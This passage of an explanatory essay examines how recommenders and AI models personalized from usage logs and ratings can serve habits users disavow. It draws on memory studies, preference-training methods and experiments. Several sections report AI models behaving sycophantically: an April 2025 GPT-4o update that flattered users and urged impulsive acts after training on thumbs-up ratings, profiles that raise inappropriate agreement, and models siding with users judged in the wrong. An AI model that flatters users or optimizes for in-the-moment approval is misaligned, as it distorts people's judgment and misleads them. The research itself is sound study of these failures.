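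The results don't show that ideal recommendations are better overall, because enjoyment is a benefit too. Someone who reads gossip for 20 minutes to unwind after work may fully endorse it. The word "ideally" probably steers people toward whatever sounds like self-improvement, even though the preferences they endorse could include plenty of fun.

The same tendency to give respectable answers may have affected the outcomes. A person who thinks she ought to read about personal finance is likely to say that an article about it left her better off, whether or not she ever uses the advice. The researchers did not measure any later change in her finances. They recorded whether people intended to return, not whether they did, and nobody had to pay what they offered. The difference in intention to return is also the smallest in the table. The results concern one article in one session, so they can't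 show whether people would get used to a feed of such articles or stop opening it.

The experiment shows that a system can predict people's stated ideals from their ordinary reactions if it has first learned from people who supplied both. A tutoring service could similarly ask a few hundred students what kind of help they would ideally have received, then use their answers to interpret the requests of students it had never asked.

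### Re-ranked feeds in everyday use

Researchers have studied effects over days or months by changing people's real feeds, usually with a browser extension that rearranges posts. Most of these experiments aimed to reduce political hostility, and few used each person's own stated preferences. They still provide evidence about what engagement measures, because they show how people behave when a feed contains less of what provokes them.

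In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski and colleagues hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. They recruited the 742 participants mainly through Twitter ads. Those who saw less toxic content spent less time on the three sites and saw fewer ads there, but spent more time on other platforms. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found that toxic content makes people curious. That would explain why people can pay attention to a post without wanting more like it, as when they clicked on Twitter notifications and then chose "See less often".

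Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. They moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign, which changed how people felt about the opposing party. According to ScienceBlog, people who saw more of these posts reported more anger and sadness while using X, but not when asked later, away from the site. Those who saw fewer spent somewhat less time there. Milli and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign that a feed can become less hostile without people liking and sharing less, so the effect on engagement probably depends on whether it is measured by time spent or by likes and shares.

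The largest of these experiments had mixed results. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. On average, the alternatives reduced a measure of dislike between the parties by 0.03 SD, a very small effect. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X. Stafford reports in *Another algorithm is possible* that one of the researchers said they don't know why.

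The alternative rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence, and people who saw them reported more negative experiences on social media. With so many participants over six months, the experiment would probably have detected a large average improvement in well-being. It could have missed smaller effects, and the effects on phones could be larger, since the extension worked only on desktop computers. The rankings also reflected the researchers' ideas of a better feed, not what each user wanted, so the null result is only weak evidence about whether a feed based on a person's endorsed preferences would make that person better off.

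*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested that idea more directly. People described what they wanted in a feed, and an interview then drew out further preferences, which almost everyone added to their descriptions and approved. But they did not prefer the resulting feeds. One participant felt that the simpler baseline feed had listened and that the interview-based one hadn't "at all". The interviews revealed what people cared about but not how much each thing mattered, so a feed built on a few important details could do better than one built on a long list. The student could have this problem if her assistant learned that she likes hints, Spanish and short replies, then gave her a hint too short to be useful.

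People's choices of what to follow may also be evidence, but those choices go out of date. Braghieri (2026) reports an experiment that prompted some Facebook users to reconsider which news pages they followed and gave them a simple tool for changing the list. Many made large changes, which brought their lists closer to their stated preferences and made the sources more reliable and less slanted. Telling people how slanted and reliable their sources were had no effect unless they also got the tool.

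Braghieri's result makes the Twitter audit harder to interpret, because the audit treats the accounts people follow as their deliberate choices. If many users haven't looked at their lists in years, the chronological tweets partly reflect old interests and neglect. Engagement-ranked tweets might then have scored slightly higher overall because the chronological baseline was poor. The result is also encouraging for designers, since users had been putting up with sources they would readily replace once it was easy to do so.

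Experiments that switch a feed off can miss effects that started earlier. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Moving the other way had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effects from turning off the algorithm. Those null results are sound evidence about the effects of leaving an algorithmic feed, but they can't show how the feed had already affected people.

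Small changes can also have large effects because the recommender learns from how users react to them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a video platform that altered at most one in 400 of a user's recommendations. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2% and night use by nearly 15%, and some of the effect on engagement lasted for several weeks. The researchers found signs that the recommender had adapted to the campaign. A platform that judged such a change by engagement alone would count it as a success, although some of the people who watched more at night may have lost sleep they wanted.

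### What ratings of single items can and cannot show

The Twitter audit and the article experiment both rely on people's reactions to individual posts or articles. Item-level surveys like these are good at showing that people engage with content they don't approve of. If a user lingers on a hostile tweet and then says she doesn't want tweets like it, her lingering was not an endorsement. With enough such answers, a platform can find the kinds of content for which engagement is most misleading, such as political tweets.

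The answers are harder to use for deciding what to show instead. "Tweets like this one" could refer to the author, the subject or the tone, and a user who says no to a rude tweet about housing might want a polite one. Her answer also depends on what she knows at the time. If she believes a false claim in a post, she may rate the post highly and regret that only when she learns the truth. Both problems would remain even if she answered honestly and took her time.

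Ratings of individual items also don't show how a user judges the whole feed. Someone might watch 60 one-minute videos in an evening, say yes to each when asked, and still wish she had stopped after 20. Her answers wouldn't show this because each question was about a single video, not the total time she spent. Similarly, in the two-self model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user can like an item without being glad of a longer session.

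The mix of items in a feed matters too. A Twitter user might rate every tweet from her own party above every tweet from the other, but still want to see a few of her opponents' tweets to know what they think. A feed of her ten highest-rated tweets could leave all of those out. Kim and colleagues' interviewees arranged a whole feed at once, so they could consider variety in a way that the people rating tweets one at a time could not.

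People's opinions of whole feeds can differ from their opinions of the contents. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a poll in which 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, although users in the Twitter audit had rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall. Among the heaviest users, 44% preferred the algorithm and 38% preferred chronological order. They may use social media more because the algorithm serves them well, or they may have grown used to its selections.

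The student's case most clearly shows the limit of rating solutions one at a time. If her assistant asked after each solution whether it had been worth having, she could truthfully say yes every time, because she was tired on Monday, had a lab report due on Tuesday, and faced an unusually hard problem on Thursday. But she disavows needing a solution four nights a week, and a rating of any single solution doesn't measure that.

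## How usage logs become a personalized language model

To personalize an assistant, a developer has to change either what the language model reads before replying or the model itself. Most products do the first, typically by adding information about the user to the system prompt, a block of text that the model reads before the user's message (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, *PRISM-X*, 2026). Developers can instead train the model on people's ratings or choices, which adjusts the numerical weights that determine what it writes.

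### From a late-night request to a stored preference

Many assistants now have a memory of notes or summaries from past conversations, which they add to the model's input in later ones. Suppose the student's assistant has one, and on Thursday at eleven she asks for the complete solution to a calculus problem and gives the reply a thumbs-up. The log records the exchange but not that she understood little of the solution.

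The system then selects what to keep, and most messages produce no note. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT conversations that had each produced at least one memory, and even in those, only about one message in eleven produced one. According to OpenAI's documentation, which they quote, ChatGPT may save details that could be useful in future conversations. The calculus problem itself probably wouldn't qualify. The student's way of asking might, especially since she had asked the same way on Monday and Tuesday. Her single request for feedback on Wednesday is less likely to be saved.

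Next, a model condenses the selected material. It might write "User asks for complete solutions to calculus problems", which is accurate. A later update could shorten this to "Prefers complete answers". This version omits both the subject and the hour, so it could also affect how the assistant helps with her essays. Changing "asks for" to "prefers" also adds a claim about her wishes that goes beyond what she did.

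ChatGPT has made similar guesses. When a participant in the study by Dash and colleagues asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is reasonable, but the participant might have been choosing music for someone else.

On the following Monday, the student pastes in a new problem and writes "can you help me with this?" She could be asking for a hint or a solution. According to OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant personal context when that is likely to improve a reply. A search might return "Prefers complete answers" but miss a note from Sunday about hints. Even if it returned both, the model would have two short, conflicting notes and no record of how often or why she had expressed either preference.

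Without the first note, the model might have asked how much help she wanted. With it, the model writes out every step.

A system that reviews many conversations at once could do better. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that combines information from many chats and updates it over time. Older saved memories depended on strong cues in a single conversation, such as an instruction to remember something. A process that reviewed the student's whole week could connect her Sunday remark with her weeknight requests, but it could also treat the remark as an exception to an established pattern.

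Keeping a memory current is also harder for preferences than for facts. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The student's Monday request is newer than her Sunday remark, but that doesn't make the remark out of date.

### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT accounts. They recruited 80 regular users, who obtained their own records under European data protection law and donated them. Sixty-five of the 80 had memory entries.

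To find out who had initiated each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed an explicit request. They concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% on its own.

The true share of entries that ChatGPT initiated is probably somewhat lower, because the search can miss requests to remember something. For example, "From now on, answer in Spanish" contains none of the words that Dash and colleagues list. Those words are also all English, while 48 of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But even if the search missed three out of every four requests, ChatGPT would have initiated more than 80% of the entries.

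The researchers then used another model to label the entries, and it found psychological information, such as emotions, beliefs or intentions, in 52% of them. Nearly three-quarters of these recorded a desire, a category that covers preferences, wishes, aspirations and goals. This category could include both "User likes Nirvana" and "The user has expressed a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life." The system inferred the taste for Nirvana from a request, whereas the person seems to have stated the aim of changing his life. An assistant that treats both as preferences loses evidence about which one the user endorses.

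Dash and colleagues report that 84% of entries were directly grounded in the user's context. They measured this by how many of an entry's words also appeared in the user's history, which included earlier memories as well as messages, so an entry that repeated a mistaken memory could look well grounded. When they compared entries only with the user's messages in the same conversation, the overlap was 63%.

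They also had a model judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some low ratings arose because the judge had no access to files users had uploaded.

But an accurate memory may still record something the person doesn't endorse. One entry recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and limited access to doctors. The user may have said exactly that and still wanted to see a doctor. If so, an assistant that took the entry as a reason to offer more medical advice would be using accurate information to prolong a reliance the user never wanted.

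Similarly, the memory "User asks for complete solutions on weeknights" would match the student's transcripts, but someone would have to ask her whether she endorses the pattern. The study compared memories with transcripts, so it did not measure immediate liking or later approval.

OpenAI's tests of its newer memory system have the same limit. They check whether ChatGPT recalls useful facts, follows known preferences and accounts for the passage of time. For example, a user who says she is vegetarian should get vegetarian recipes. This tests preferences she has stated and still holds well enough, but it doesn't test whether she wants the assistant to act on a habit.

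Protecting privacy can also remove evidence of what people endorse. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewords prompts to reveal less about the user. One of its training examples turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The user would get much the same answer, and the log would no longer tie the habit to a named person. But the log would also lose "I really need to", which was the evidence that this person wanted to quit.

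### Training on one person's choices or everyone's

Training usually starts from comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the reply someone preferred and one they liked less. One approach is to train a separate reward model to predict which replies people will prefer, then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization, the method that Kirk and colleagues used, does without the reward model. For each comparison, it adjusts the assistant to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

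loss = −ln σ(*k*[ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) − ln(*p*₂/*r*₂)])

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to the preferred and rejected replies, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the probabilities the original model gave them. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *k* controls how far the model moves from the original.

Suppose the student sees a solution and a hint side by side and picks the solution. Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the solution and halves that of the hint, the expression in square brackets becomes ln 4. With *k* set to 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

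The formula does not include the time of night, the reason for her choice, or how close the choice was. If she rated the solution 100 and the hint 95, the comparison would count as much as if she had rated the hint 10.

Her log doesn't contain a comparison. On Thursday she saw one reply and gave it a thumbs-up. A developer would have to supply a second reply and assume she liked it less, or use a method that can learn from single ratings.

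In pooled training, the model learns from everyone's comparisons without any information about who made them. It can still adapt to the kind of request, because people who write similar prompts often want similar replies. If most students choose solutions when they paste in a problem, the model will tend to give solutions to a classmate who has never used it.

Training can also include a representation of each person. In the version that Kirk and colleagues tested, the model receives ten "soft tokens" before the user's prompt, which are lists of numbers that work like words but have no readable meaning. The system makes them by mixing components that all users share, in proportions it learns for each person.

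Training uses every comparison twice, once with that person's tokens and once with a generic set meant for new users. It adjusts both the tokens and the model weights that all users share to minimize a weighted average of the two losses. The student's choice of a solution would therefore slightly affect the responses other users get. Her own tokens might have the same effect as the sentence "Prefers complete answers", but she couldn't read that sentence in them.

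### Whether people prefer models fitted to them

Kirk and colleagues tested these methods on the people whose data they had used. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had described how they wanted AI to behave, talked with various language models and rated the replies. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to try four versions of Meta's Llama model. The first was the original. The second was trained on pooled ratings from the earlier study, and the third was also trained with learned soft tokens for each person. The prompt for the fourth included a description of the participant, based on either demographics alone or demographics plus a profile that another model had written from the participant's earlier answers, conversations and ratings.

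Participants didn't know which version was which. In each round, they sent an opening message to all four versions and picked the best reply. They then chatted with all four for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them and saying how much they would pay for each. The rounds covered a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing.

| | Personal training | Pooled training | Original model | Personal prompt |
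|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for best opening reply | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Rating out of 100, compared with original | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Weekly payment, compared with original | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |

The payments were hypothetical. Participants liked both trained models better than the original, but about three-quarters of the gain in ratings came with pooled training. Personal training added 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, a statistically significant but small improvement. When participants ranked the models after chatting, the researchers couldn't detect a difference in how often the personal and pooled versions came first.

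The poor result for personal prompts should be interpreted cautiously, because reply length explains much of it. Opening replies averaged 262 characters from the prompted model, 306 from the original and 355 from the trained models, and people tended to pick longer ones. After adjusting for length, the researchers found that people were no longer significantly less likely to choose the prompted model than the original. Personal training kept a significant advantage, so length didn't account for all of its benefit. The experiment also used fairly small models with fixed descriptions, whereas commercial assistants run on much larger models and can retrieve different notes for different requests.

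These results measure immediate liking. Participants judged each model within minutes of first using it, in a session that took 52 minutes on average, and didn't have to face the consequences of following its advice. The trained models were also more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with or flatter the user), and participants tended to reward this.

Participants' behavior poorly predicted even their immediate opinions. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the one they said they preferred in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with 25% for picking one of the four at random. A developer who trained on those signals would often have favored a different model from the one the participant had just said was best.

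People's written descriptions of their preferences were much more stable. When participants saw the descriptions they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected how they wanted AI to behave. Nearly half made edits, but mostly small ones. This is some evidence of later approval, though participants approved their own general descriptions, not a model's behavior over those two years.

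Participants were also more comfortable with personalization based on their ratings or stated preferences than with personalization that inferred their preferences without asking. The two kinds of methods averaged 74 and 53, respectively, on a 100-point scale of acceptability. Chat history fell in between. Participants considered it useful but felt it gave them less control.

### Why simulated users are not enough

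Developers often test personalization on simulated users, which are language models playing particular people. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment this way, giving each simulated user a real participant's demographics and self-descriptions. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real participants had. But they picked the individual participant's favorite only 32% of the time, or 40% when they read that participant's real conversations instead. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time.

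A simulation can help find a model that many people will like, but it is weak evidence that a model suits one person. It can also be circular, because a simulated student built from the note "Prefers complete answers" would probably approve of complete answers, whatever the real student thought.

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, found similar problems with research assistants. Of the 31 personalization papers they reviewed from a major language-processing conference in 2025, only two included tests with real end users. They then built an assistant called MyScholarQA and tested it both with and without real users.

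A researcher gives MyScholarQA some papers that reflect her interests. The system uses them to infer a profile of what she knows, how she works and writes, who she writes for and what positions she takes. When she asks a question, it suggests ways to tailor the answer, such as adding a section on evaluation methods. It then finds relevant papers and writes a report that follows the suggestions she approves.

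In tests with simulated researchers, an AI judge rated 97% of the statements in the system's profiles as consistent with the papers they cited, and the system's reports beat those of competing systems on most measures. But its personalized suggestions conflicted with the researcher's question in 16% to 28% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 7% to 11% for generic suggestions. A profile can bias an answer toward someone's usual interests even when she has asked about something else.

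Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 people for 90 minutes each while they used the system. The participants found 73% of its profiles, suggestions and reports satisfactory, but they also identified nine kinds of flaw that the AI judges had missed. Some profiles overstated a person's expertise. Others applied something true of a few papers to all of the person's work, which is the same mistake as turning weeknight calculus requests into "Prefers complete answers". AI judges predicted the participants' satisfaction no better than always guessing the most common answer would have.

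The interviews measured satisfaction during use. This is a better measure of quality for a research report than for a homework solution, because a scientist reading a report can often tell whether it answers her question. But she might discover weeks later that it had steered her away from important work outside her usual field. In an earlier trial, five people rated their reports afterward by email, and all preferred the personalized versions. They had more time to think, but they were still rating the reports rather than the reports' effects on their research.

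### Chats, connected accounts and personal agents

Current products can draw on more than chats. According to OpenAI's memory article, ChatGPT can use past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. It can also use custom instructions, in which people state how they want it to respond. These sources differ greatly as evidence of what someone endorses. The student could write "give me hints for calculus" in her custom instructions but ask for full solutions in her chats, and the article gives no rule for resolving such a conflict.

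Users can see only part of what shapes a reply. ChatGPT shows a summary of what it remembers and may list the sources behind a personalized answer, but OpenAI says both can be incomplete. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it.

On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. OpenAI says it doesn't train its general models on information that ChatGPT retrieves from a connected Google account, but it lists exceptions, including conversations that users submit as feedback by pressing thumbs up or down. If the student pressed thumbs up on a quick answer based on her email, that could count as permission to train on the conversation, including information from her email, as well as on her rating.

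At other companies, some services train on conversations only if users agree, while others do so unless users opt out, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026). Many let people view and delete individual memories.

Personal agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, collect a broader record. OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, in September 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling, travel and budgeting among their uses. According to OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and gradually learns a user's preferences and ways of thinking.

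OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, gives the example of a dot that detects a price cut on a television the user bought weeks earlier. It checks the store's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. It needs a record of the purchase to do this. The user almost certainly endorses getting money back, so this use of the log benefits her.

The same kind of record can also contain habits that the user disavows. Someone might order takeout most evenings and tell a friend by email that she wants to cook more. An agent with access to both the orders and the email would have better evidence of what she endorses than a delivery app does. But if it learned only from the orders, it might start suggesting takeout at seven every night.

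OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users choose which apps to connect and can set Custom Rules, and that a separate check takes place before a dot acts. These measures can stop an agent from doing something the user has ruled out, but they depend on her having thought of it.

The Japanese announcement says people will feel a dot's true value when it delivers work before they think of asking, and the work looks as if they had finished it themselves. That would be welcome for a refund request or a travel booking, but the student could sit down at eleven and find Thursday's problem set already solved.

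## What happens when a model is fitted to habits its user disavows

An assistant that solves a student's problem set before she asks has predicted her behavior correctly, but it may still have served her badly. It may have recorded a few tired evenings as a lasting preference, or been trained to favor responses that get a thumbs-up late at night. Even if the solutions are good and she is glad to have them, they may replace practice she values more.

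Each of these failures needs its own evidence, and research so far provides only part of it. Experiments show that flattery can distort people's judgment, and that some people grow attached to a chatbot while liking it less. They don't show that personalization from usage logs caused the harm, because a model can flatter everyone without any data about them. They also don't show that people disavow their use.

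### A lapse that becomes a trait

Suppose the student has a cold and three deadlines in the second week of term and copies every solution that week, so the assistant stores the note "Prefers complete answers". By the fourth week she is well and has time to work, but the assistant still gives her full solutions because of the note.

Researchers could test whether this happens to real users by asking them after a few weeks which stored notes describe how they want the assistant to treat them. They could then run the same requests with and without the rejected notes and ask each person which reply they would have preferred, without saying which was which. Dash and colleagues, who studied ChatGPT's memories, and Balepur and colleagues, who studied research profiles, covered only parts of this test, because neither group asked people whether they endorsed notes about their habits.

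People who design memory systems know about the problem. *TransMem* (2026) observes that people's conversations mix outdated preferences, passing states and current intentions. It stores each change of preference as a separate record, so that the assistant can look up which preference replaced which. That works well for someone who used to eat meat and is now a vegetarian. In the student's case, the system would record a change from solutions to hints on Sunday, and would then have to decide whether Monday's request was a change back. If it treated each Monday's request as a change back, it would have eight accurate records after a month, and on most days the latest one would favor solutions.

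*QUMem* (2026) has the more demanding goal of separating tendencies that still hold from those that are obsolete or belong to a particular context. A system that did this might replace "Prefers complete answers" with "Wants complete calculus solutions late on weeknights". The new note would do less damage because it would no longer affect her essays or her weekends. But it also describes the disavowed habit more exactly, so the assistant would give her those solutions more reliably, and neither note records whether she approves of the habit.

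Tests of memory have a similar gap. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a model has to choose between ignoring a user's past preferences, partly keeping them, and basing its reply on them. Scoring the model requires knowing the right choice in advance. That choice is easy to identify when the memory is a love of jazz and the question is about taxes, but for the student's Monday request it depends on whether she endorses the stored preference.

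*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead trains a reward model on users' comparisons of replies that use memory in different ways. The model predicts whether and how memory should influence a reply. The paper cites earlier findings that personal details in a reply can seem unnecessary, distracting, sycophantic or intrusive. People can notice those faults as they read. But the student would notice nothing wrong with a full solution at eleven at night, so a reward model trained on her choices would give that use of memory a high score.

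### Approval at the time of reading

On Thursday night, the student reads through a solution and types that she probably doesn't need to know why the fourth step works. The model could agree that she has the main idea, or warn her that quizzes tend to test that step. She would give the first reply a thumbs-up that night, but after Friday's quiz she would wish she had received the second. A model trained on her ratings would learn only from the judgment she made on Thursday.

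A direct test would have the same people rate the same replies early and again later, then train one model on each set of ratings. If the model trained on the early ratings flattered people more, the timing of the ratings would be the cause. Most of the available evidence covers only early ratings.

The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably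 amplified the shift.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. It had relied on users' approval in the moment both to train the model and to check the result, so the check had the same weakness as the training.

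The episode shows that ratings can help push a model toward flattery. It is weaker evidence about personalization, since the update changed the model for everyone and combined several modifications whose effects nobody has separated. It is also unclear whether users disavowed what they had liked. OpenAI withdrew the model on its own judgment and does not report asking the people who had pressed thumbs-up whether they still approved.

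### How much flattery people's choices reward

Ordinary preference data may favor flattery less than the ChatGPT episode suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of sycophancy at three stages, from the data that developers train on to the profiles that assistants read. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim, preference or self-assessment called for correction, qualification or resistance, so telling the student that a correct answer is correct wouldn't count.

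A language model first scored about 42,000 examples from three public datasets, in which people had chosen between replies, for how far each reply agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. In the rest, the two replies scored the same. The gap was 10.6 points in a dataset from Anthropic and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries.

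The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, and much of it was therefore harmless. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task may explain part of the difference, because Chatbot Arena's voters choose what they personally like and the annotators may have been thinking more about values. If so, the student could reward a flattering reply when she was using it so she could get to bed, even if she would reject the same reply when asked to assess it on a form.

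The researchers did not train a model on these choices, so we can't tell from the gaps how much flattery such training would produce. A second experiment suggests that a small leaning can grow during training. Many developers now have an AI judge grade replies as a model is trained. The researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, and had a model write grading rules for each. For example, the rules for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". For each value, the researchers then trained one small Llama model using these rules and another using rules that favored the opposite value.

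After ten training steps, models rewarded for the chosen values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points (39.9% against 36.9%). The researchers had selected the values most likely to have this effect, so the figure is not an estimate of what happens in commercial training. When they picked 20 values at random, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it.

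### What a profile adds

The third experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues bears most directly on personalization. They wrote messages for invented users, each containing a claim that a good reply would often need to challenge. They sent these messages to 14 models, either alone or preceded by a one-paragraph profile of the user, a long conversation, or both.

A profile placed directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different invented user made little difference, so the effect came from the match between the profile and the message, not from personal text in general.

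Long conversations had smaller effects. A conversation with an invented user, without any profile, added 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the message came from a different user. A conversation of the same length about mathematics, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points. When a technical conversation like this came between the profile and the message, the rate rose by only 2.4 points overall. Assistants that insert their notes just before each new message may therefore be putting them where they do the most harm. The researchers suggest leaving out the profile when a request calls for factual correction or disagreement. The student's assistant could, for example, use its notes on her to choose a language and a notation, but ignore them when she asks whether she has understood a step.

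OpenAI made a more cautious claim about its own product. It wrote that memory sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy, but that it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. The two findings are compatible because the effect of a profile varied so much between models.

This experiment is good evidence that personal information can make replies worse. But the researchers describe it as a stress test, because the profiles were explicit and complete, while a real assistant's notes may be sparse or wrong. The profiles also described invented people, so nobody could say whether they disavowed the habits listed. Even if the student's notes correctly say that she values efficiency, her assistant might agree too readily that skipping the fourth step is efficient, so having her approve the notes might not stop the flattery.

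### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that flattery from AI models changes how people judge their own behavior. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

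They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. The model affirmed what some participants had done and disapproved of what the rest had done. People who talked with the affirming model rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologize, change their behavior or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to it.

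In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict, and the effects on their judgment were larger. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of participants who had received disapproving advice apologized or admitted fault in their letters to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Flattery influenced people equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a person, and whether its tone was warm or neutral, so an assistant's maker could not fix the problem with a disclaimer or a cooler style.

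These are randomized experiments, so they show that affirming advice and disapproving advice have different effects. Without a neutral group, they can't show how much of the difference came from each kind of advice. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

The study also tested flattery rather than a model fitted to one person's log. Everyone in the affirming group got affirmation, whatever their history, and the model knew nothing about them beyond the chat. The researchers asked participants about the advice's quality and whether they would return right after they received it, when they were most convinced. They did not ask whether participants would choose such an adviser after hearing the other side of the argument. Some would surely say no. Others might stand by their choice because the advice had persuaded them they had done nothing wrong,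 which would make their approval hard to interpret even if it lasted.

### Ratings and regret in real conversations

People sometimes return to a chat to say they regret following its advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for such cases in conversations with Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, employs several of them. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a chat log, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. A typical example is a user who asks what to text a partner, sends the reply word for word, and comes back to ask what to send next.

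Language models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or invented facts, made up 0.076% of conversations. Moderate cases were far more common in some areas. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three outcomes.

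Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, for all three outcomes. When the text contained signs that the harm had occurred, ratings were still above average if people had adopted false beliefs, and most of those users showed no regret. But ratings were well below average if people had acted or judged against their own values. Some of these users had sent messages that the assistant drafted, and wrote afterward that "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition.

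The last group comes closest to showing that people disavow help they once wanted, but the researchers found signs of such actions in only 0.018% of the December conversations, or roughly 270. The method also partly explains the low ratings, because the classifier often recognized these cases by their expressions of regret, and someone who has just written that she regrets a message is unlikely to press thumbs-up.

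Nobody asked users later whether they still agreed with their ratings. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and the researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they can't say how many people who pressed thumbs-up would have taken it back a month later. The figures probably undercount regret, because people can regret a message without reopening the chat to say so.

The high ratings don't prove that people were acting against their considered wishes either. Most of these people had asked for verdicts and scripts, and Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings may reflect a lasting desire to defer. Many people defer to a doctor and endorse doing so, and someone who finds it hard to write to a landlord could likewise endorse sending whatever the assistant drafts.

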